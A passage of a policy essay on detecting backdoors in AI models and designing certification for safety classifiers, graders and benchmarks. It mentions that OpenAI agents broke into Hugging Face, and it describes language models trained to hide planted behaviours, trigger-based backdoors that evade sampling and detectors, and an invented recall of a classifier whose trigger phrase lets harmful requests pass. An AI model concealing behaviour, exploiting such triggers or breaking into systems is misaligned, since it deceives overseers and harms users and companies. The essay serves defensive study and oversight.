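These theorems describe the most capable saboteur, so detectors could still catch less careful ones. Researchers test the detectors on models in which they have planted a known behaviour.

The largest effort was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison and becomes much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing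 but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

Some models had vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. A model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, for example, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Detecting such a shortcut reveals a real fault but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

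*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests a different method, in which an AI agent questions the suspect model. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained each version not to admit its behaviour. They told the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses after each investigation.

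When the agent used only ordinary conversation, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The results depended heavily on how the suspect model had learned its behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned from written descriptions. The tool made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

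Tools that examined the model's internal calculations did worse than the best questioning tools, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Although full access can only help the auditor in the theorems, in practice it helps only if the auditor can interpret what it finds. AuditBench suggests that evidence an agent doesn't understand can distract it.

A certifier's task is harder because a saboteur would probably choose a rare trigger, whereas many of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversation. A certifier also doesn't know whether a model has a hidden behaviour. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

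When tampering is rare, most of the classifiers that a detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 classifiers have a back door, and that a detector catches six of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 105 classifiers, of which 99 would be clean. The certifier would need a second, more reliable test before rejecting any of them.

Models used to test detection methods need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen 3 14B. Seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all of them. This is promising, but a method that succeeds 65% of the time would succeed on all seven about one time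 in 20. The screening also removed the models with the weakest behaviour, which were probably the hardest cases.

Finding a trigger makes repair easier. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for removing planted behaviour from a language model, but the user must already know the trigger and how it appears in the input. The tests covered only a few kinds of artificial back door and did not check whether a model could relearn the behaviour later. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain that they have cleaned a model completely.

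### Ordinary errors of model graders

A model grader also makes mistakes that nobody planted. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human judges at choosing the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time. Graders can also favour long answers or answers written in their own style. Newer models may do better, so users should test their own grader on the task they are using it for.

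Such errors are easier to handle than a back door because they show up in a random sample. Let s be the share of harmful replies that a grader catches, f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, and π the true share of harmful replies. The grader will report

πs + (1 − π)f, so π = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a sample labelled by people shows that the grader flags 80% of harmful replies (s) and 3% of harmless ones (f). If it flags 5% of a model's replies, the true share of harmful replies is about 2.6%. Anyone comparing two models should measure s and f separately for each, because a grader that is less likely to flag replies in one company's style would otherwise make that company's model look safer.

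The AuditBench results also depend on this kind of accuracy, because a language model decided whether each guess matched the planted behaviour. But correcting for average errors doesn't protect against a back door with a trigger. If the trigger doesn't occur in the labelled sample, the grader will have the same s and f as one without a back door.

### Controls that don't depend on detection

Inspecting a finished model can't rule out a back door, so a certifier needs controls on how developers make the model and how people use it.

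| Control | Concealed weakness it mainly addresses | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded training data and code | Behaviour planted through the data or code | Tampered random numbers, false records |
| Repeated training by a second party | Weights that did not come from the recorded process | Anything already in the data or code |
| Graders from independent suppliers | A planted or withheld flaw in one supplier's model | Flaws that the models share |
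| Human checks of a random share | Errors nobody has noticed, and triggers that someone uses often | A trigger that someone uses once |

Training records let an investigator search for suspicious examples and trace a fault to its source. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, though they think it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. Records of data and code alone would not reveal the tampering in the full-access constructions of 2022 or in that of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the supplier runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

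The supplier therefore shouldn't be free to choose those numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could provide them, the supplier could prove it drew them fairly, or several organisations could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one is honest. This serves the same purpose as deriving Dual EC's constants from a seed. The supplier would also have to prove that it ran the training correctly, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach works best when the customer specifies the training method, because a supplier hired for its expertise chooses the method too and has more places to hide something.

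A second party can repeat the training with the recorded data, code and random numbers, then compare the weights, much as in a reproducible build. The developer has to plan for this, because rounding errors on parallel hardware can depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. Alternatively, the second party can train with fresh random numbers and use the resulting model in place of the original. It can't check the original by comparing weights, because the two models will differ, but a supplier who had tampered only with the original random numbers would have no key to the new model. Both methods cost about as much as the original training, so they are more realistic for a small safety classifier than for a large language model.

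Using graders from different suppliers protects against a trigger that only one grader contains. The suppliers need different training data and starting models, since two classifiers built from the same public model may have the same flaw. Blocking every message that either classifier rejects also increases false alarms. Two classifiers that each wrongly reject 2% of harmless messages could together reject nearly 4%.

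Having people check a random sample of verdicts works well when cheating requires many wrong verdicts. To raise a score by five percentage points on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a rigged grader must pass 50 wrong answers. Someone who checks 60 random verdicts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors, provided they can recognise a wrong answer. But a person who wants a safety classifier to let through one harmful request needs only one wrong verdict. If people review a random 1% of requests, they have a 99% chance of missing that one. A second, independent classifier is more useful here because it can examine every request.

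## Designing certification for AI evaluation and safety components

A certificate can record what a laboratory measured on a particular version of a safety classifier and require the supplier and users to act when somebody finds a fault, but it can't guarantee that the classifier has no back door. Existing AI laws and standards mostly deal with developers and auditors, so anyone drafting a certification scheme for benchmarks, graders and classifiers has to make most of the decisions from scratch. Cryptography offers useful experience, but some of its lessons don't apply to AI components.

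### What the certificate covers

Cryptographers largely agree on what counts as breaking a cipher, but "safe" and "capable" have no agreed definition. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or from someone planning a murder. A laboratory can't test whether a classifier is safe if the certificate doesn't define "safe".

The scheme should therefore certify a narrow claim. For a safety classifier, the certificate should state the written policy on what to block, the languages covered and the threshold, which is the score above which a message is blocked. With most classifiers, the user sets this threshold, and moving it changes both how many harmful messages get through and how many harmless ones are blocked. For a benchmark, the certificate should cover the tasks, grader and harness together, because all three affect the score.

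Before testing starts, several people should label the same sample independently, and the certifier should publish how often they disagree. If trained reviewers disagree on 8% of messages, a claimed accuracy of 99% depends heavily on whose labels the laboratory used. The certifier can make the policy more precise until reviewers agree more often, or leave out the disputed messages and say so on the certificate.

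Under Common Criteria, a vendor can leave awkward functions out of its Security Target. An AI scheme can avoid this by writing one set of claims for each type of component, as Common Criteria does for some kinds of product in documents called protection profiles.

Certifying one exact version also works well for AI components. The certificate can include a hash of the file that holds the weights, which a customer can recompute in seconds. If the supplier runs the classifier on its own computers, customers don't have the file and can't check the hash. The certifier can instead occasionally send the classifier messages that the certified version has already scored, and check that the scores match. This known-answer test can reveal that the supplier has quietly replaced the classifier, but it can't show that the classifier is good.

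### Changes and expiry

AES works as it did in 2001, but a classifier has to change because people keep finding new ways to phrase a forbidden request. If every change voided the certificate, suppliers would put off repairs, as OpenSSL did when correcting one line would have meant formal retesting. But a small repair may have large effects, because retraining a model to block one phrase can change how it classifies unrelated messages.

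A workable rule would let a supplier release an urgent repair immediately, with the certificate marked "retest pending" until a laboratory has tested the new version on fresh inputs, which should take no more than 30 days. After scheduled retraining, the new version can be tested before release while the old one stays in use. A new purpose or a new underlying model needs a full application. The EU AI Act similarly lets providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release describe planned changes at the first assessment and then make them without a new one.

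NIST's certificates last five years, and the AI Act allows four or five depending on the type of system. These terms are too long for these components, given that OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. A classifier's certificate could last 12 months. A benchmark's certificate should also lapse early if the best models approach the highest attainable score, since the differences between their scores are then too small to distinguish them.

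### Who applies and who tests

Only the supplier can submit a private classifier, because the laboratory needs the weights and training records. A public benchmark may have no owner willing to apply, so anyone who relies on it should be able to submit it. Its creators should get a fixed time to answer any criticism.

The scheme should limit how often a supplier can attempt certification. Suppose a classifier must catch at least 92% of 1,000 harmful requests to pass, and each of a supplier's versions has a true catch rate of 90%. Each version has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the versions' errors are unrelated, a supplier that submits 40 of them has a better than even chance that at least one will pass. The certifier should therefore charge for every attempt and publish the number of failures.

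The supplier also shouldn't choose its laboratory. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but a certification scheme can adopt them all.

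California's new law on AI auditors has conflict-of-interest rules worth copying. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with a client during the audit. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit.

### Public methods and secret test items

Test items, unlike a cipher's specification, lose their value once suppliers can train on them. A certification scheme can still publish its method, including the labelling policy, sampling procedure and scoring program, while keeping the current items secret.

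| Approach | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public method and items | Everything | Suppliers can train on the items |
| Public method, secret items | The procedure and a few examples | Wrong answers may go unnoticed for years |
| Staged release | Each item, some time after its use | People may already have acted on faulty scores |
| Rotating sets | The procedure, and old sets if the certifier releases them | New sets are expensive and may differ in difficulty |

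The best choice for most components is to rotate the test sets and publish each one, with its labels and results, once it is retired. A few outside reviewers should also read the current set under a confidentiality agreement, because FrontierMath's secret problems contained many errors that the public had no chance to find.

To compare scores from two sets, the laboratory can run an unchanged reference classifier on both. If the classifier catches 95% of 1,000 harmful requests in the old set and 91% of 1,000 in the new one, the new set is four percentage points harder, give or take two. The laboratory also has to run the tests on its own machines, because a supplier that hosts the classifier would see every item and the certifier would have to retire the set after one use.

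The method of deriving constants from seeds carries over to AI evaluation almost unchanged. The supplier first deposits a hash of its classifier, and the certifier publishes a hash of its whole pool of labelled items. A public lottery then selects the items the laboratory uses. The supplier cannot adjust the classifier to the sample, and the certifier cannot pick items that favour or harm a particular company. When the certifier releases the items, anyone can check them against the hash.

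### Suspension and notification

The certifier should suspend a certificate if:

- a laboratory reproduces a failure that puts an identifiable kind of input outside the certified limits
- a known-answer test shows that the supplier changed the component without notice
- a review of randomly chosen benchmark tasks finds more wrong answers than the scheme allows
- the supplier refuses access or misses the deadline for answering a report.

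None of these grounds requires proof that anyone intended the fault.

Suspending a certificate helps only if the people affected hear about it, so companies should have to join a registry before citing the certificate. The certifier should also notify other suppliers that used the same underlying model or training data.

A company can replace a classifier more easily than most cryptographic components because it does not have to wait for anyone else. Benchmarks are harder to recall because their scores remain in published reports and have already influenced decisions. The registry should therefore record which decisions each user based on a benchmark, such as releasing a particular model, so that the user can reconsider them after a recall.

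### An invented case: recalling a safety classifier

In this invented case, a company called Northgate sells Sluice 4, a classifier that screens messages to chatbots. Northgate applies to have it certified for one purpose, blocking requests in English for practical help in making weapons. The laboratory tests Sluice 4 on 3,000 sampled inputs and must be 95% confident that each true error rate is below the scheme's limit.

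| Ordinary error | Inputs | Errors | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2% |

Sluice passes with 20 missed requests, but it would have failed with 22. Nine of the misses were among the 50 longest harmful messages, a miss rate of 18%, so the certifier limits the certificate to messages under 2,000 words.

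The certificate also includes a warning to users that harmful requests are much rarer in practice than in the sample. If a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, Sluice would probably miss about two of those and block about 12,000 harmless messages.

The 3,000 results are almost no evidence of whether the classifier has a secret trigger, so the scheme sets separate requirements for planted behaviour. Northgate deposits its training data and code, with a record of who supplied each part. It trains the classifier with random numbers from the certifier, and a second company repeats the training and must get the same weights. An investigator spends 200 hours looking for hidden behaviour. The certificate lists the investigator's methods and states that they can't rule out a trigger. As a condition of use, every customer must also run another supplier's classifier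 and block any message that either classifier rejects.

Forty-one companies join the registry. Seven months later, a researcher privately reports that a certain four-word phrase makes Sluice pass harmful requests.

| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | The laboratory adds the phrase to 200 requests that Sluice normally blocks, and 196 pass. With other four-word phrases, an average of three pass |
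| 6 hours | The certifier suspends the certificate and warns all 41 companies, without revealing the phrase |
| 2 days | Thirty-six companies have replied, and staff telephone the other five |
| 12 days | All 41 report that they have installed a replacement |
| 16 days | An inspection finds one company's backup server without the replacement, and the company installs it |
| 18 days | The certifier gives the companies the phrase. They search their stored messages and find it in 17 harmful requests |
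| 25 days | Investigators find 340 training examples that contain the phrase, all labelled harmless and all from one contractor |
| 60 days | The certifier publishes the phrase and a full report |

The laboratory tries other phrases because some classifiers let a harmful request through when it contains any odd text, which would also be a fault but would need a different repair. The certifier tells companies to leave Sluice running until they have a replacement, since it still blocks ordinary harmful requests.

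The second classifier had stopped 14 of the 17 requests. Repeating the training had not helped, because the bad examples were in the recorded data. But the records let investigators trace the examples to the contractor within a month. The contractor might have attached the phrase to harmless examples by accident, for instance as a standard footer. The 17 harmful requests make this less likely, though they don't identify who was responsible.

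Northgate offers to block the phrase with a simple filter, but the certifier refuses because the same contractor could have planted others. Northgate must retrain Sluice without the contractor's data and pass a test on 3,000 fresh inputs. The certifier also warns two other suppliers who used the contractor. A research group that had used Sluice as a grader has to regrade its results.

### What existing rules provide

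Most existing rules apply to the organisation that makes or audits an AI system. None of them creates a registry of users like the one above.

| Rules | Main subject | Do they certify the evaluation component? | Do they provide for recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Only if it is itself a high-risk system | Yes, for high-risk systems that break the rules |
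| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI risks | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No | No |
| NIST's AI guidance | Voluntary practices | No | No |

A harmonised standard is one that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system or model that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date of the reference to EN 18286. That standard covers how a developer organises its work, not the benchmarks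 it uses. The Commission has also requested standards on subjects such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The objector sends the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission consults a committee or other experts. It can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard, and if necessary ask for a revised standard. National representatives vote on any withdrawal. The Commission announces these decisions on its *Notification system* web page.

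A researcher who finds a flaw cannot start this procedure and must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. Withdrawing the reference ends the presumption, but nobody has to find the products that relied on the standard. If a high-risk system does not comply with the rules, the AI Act separately requires its provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and to inform its users. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the high-risk obligations now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

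Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A safety classifier inside a medical device might qualify, but a filter on an ordinary chatbot would probably remain outside the high-risk rules because the chatbot isn't a regulated product.

California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. By January 2028 the state must decide how to select and suspend them. Developers don't have to hire one. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and designated organisations must report changes every year. State officials will therefore have a rough inventory of who uses which benchmark. They could search it if a benchmark proved faulty, but the law doesn't require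 them to warn anyone.

According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met the requirements. In an injury case, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. That is safer while nobody knows how reliable the tests are, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits.

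From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register. Auditors must describe the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, though they may redact trade secrets. Each report must state what the audit did not cover. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the law, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to tell previous clients that a test they relied on was faulty.

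Illinois is stricter with developers. From 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These include publishing how they use third parties to check their safety measures, but developers still choose the benchmarks and classifiers.

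Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The definition covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A newly discovered trigger in a classifier would not qualify until one of these had occurred, so the law does not provide the kind of early warning that Sluice's users received.

Two members of Congress have released draft legislation that would have the federal government license verification organisations for large developers to hire, according to DLA Piper (2026). This draft too would regulate auditors but not the tests they use.

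ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers the work of this committee and its European counterpart for people who want to take part. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. A company certified to this standard has satisfied an auditor that its procedures are suitable, but its benchmarks could still contain many errors.

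NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary. In January 2026 the agency published draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. These are closer to what a component certification scheme needs. People drafting a scheme could turn such advice into requirements, but NIST does not validate AI benchmarks as it does cryptographic modules.

### Cost, delay and capture

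AI evaluation can be expensive. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI gave METR the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The credits helped a non-profit do useful work, but a certifier shouldn't depend on gifts from a company it is judging.

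Testing a classifier for ordinary error costs far less than investigating an attack. If three people each label 3,000 inputs at two minutes per input, the work takes 300 hours and costs $18,000 at $60 an hour. All the component's users can share that cost. The checks for planted behaviour cost more, especially repeated training, so a scheme could require them only for components that guard against severe harm. Benchmarks that need new tasks from leading experts will also stay expensive, and small research groups will need public money to have them certified.

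The objection about delay is harder to answer. According to the Council of the EU, the deadline for the AI Act's standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, and delivery was then expected in the second half of 2026. To save time, the European standards organisations decided to let drafts skip the formal vote if they had passed the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, and calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

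Publishing first and answering objections later saves time, but it is risky if an objection describes a serious flaw. A certifier in a hurry could issue a provisional certificate that expires after six months and print the unanswered objections with it.

Some critics think certification has come too early. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly argue that the Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. The senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't name any for AI. These critics have a good case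 against broad audits of how well a company manages catastrophic risk, but a weaker one against measuring how often a classifier misses a defined kind of request, which laboratories already know how to do.

Capture means that the companies subject to a scheme come to control it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. This doesn't prove that they shaped it to suit themselves, but large companies can afford requirements that would keep smaller competitors out. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Private organisations draft these standards, although the EU's highest court treats them as part of EU law, according to an earlier document from the European Ombudsman.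 Outsiders also have to buy EN 18286 to read it, as they did with the ANSI and ISO versions of Dual EC.

Excluding companies entirely would waste their knowledge. SB 813 requires working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have a motive to find faults in each other's proposals, as they did in the AES competition. But they also share an interest in easy tests, so their engineers should not hold a majority. The drafts, their authors' employers and the answers to objections should be public.

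A certifier that depends on suppliers' fees may also be reluctant to suspend a certificate, because it could lose a customer. Suppliers should therefore pay in advance, with no refund after a failure or suspension, and a separate panel with a fixed budget should decide when to suspend a certificate.
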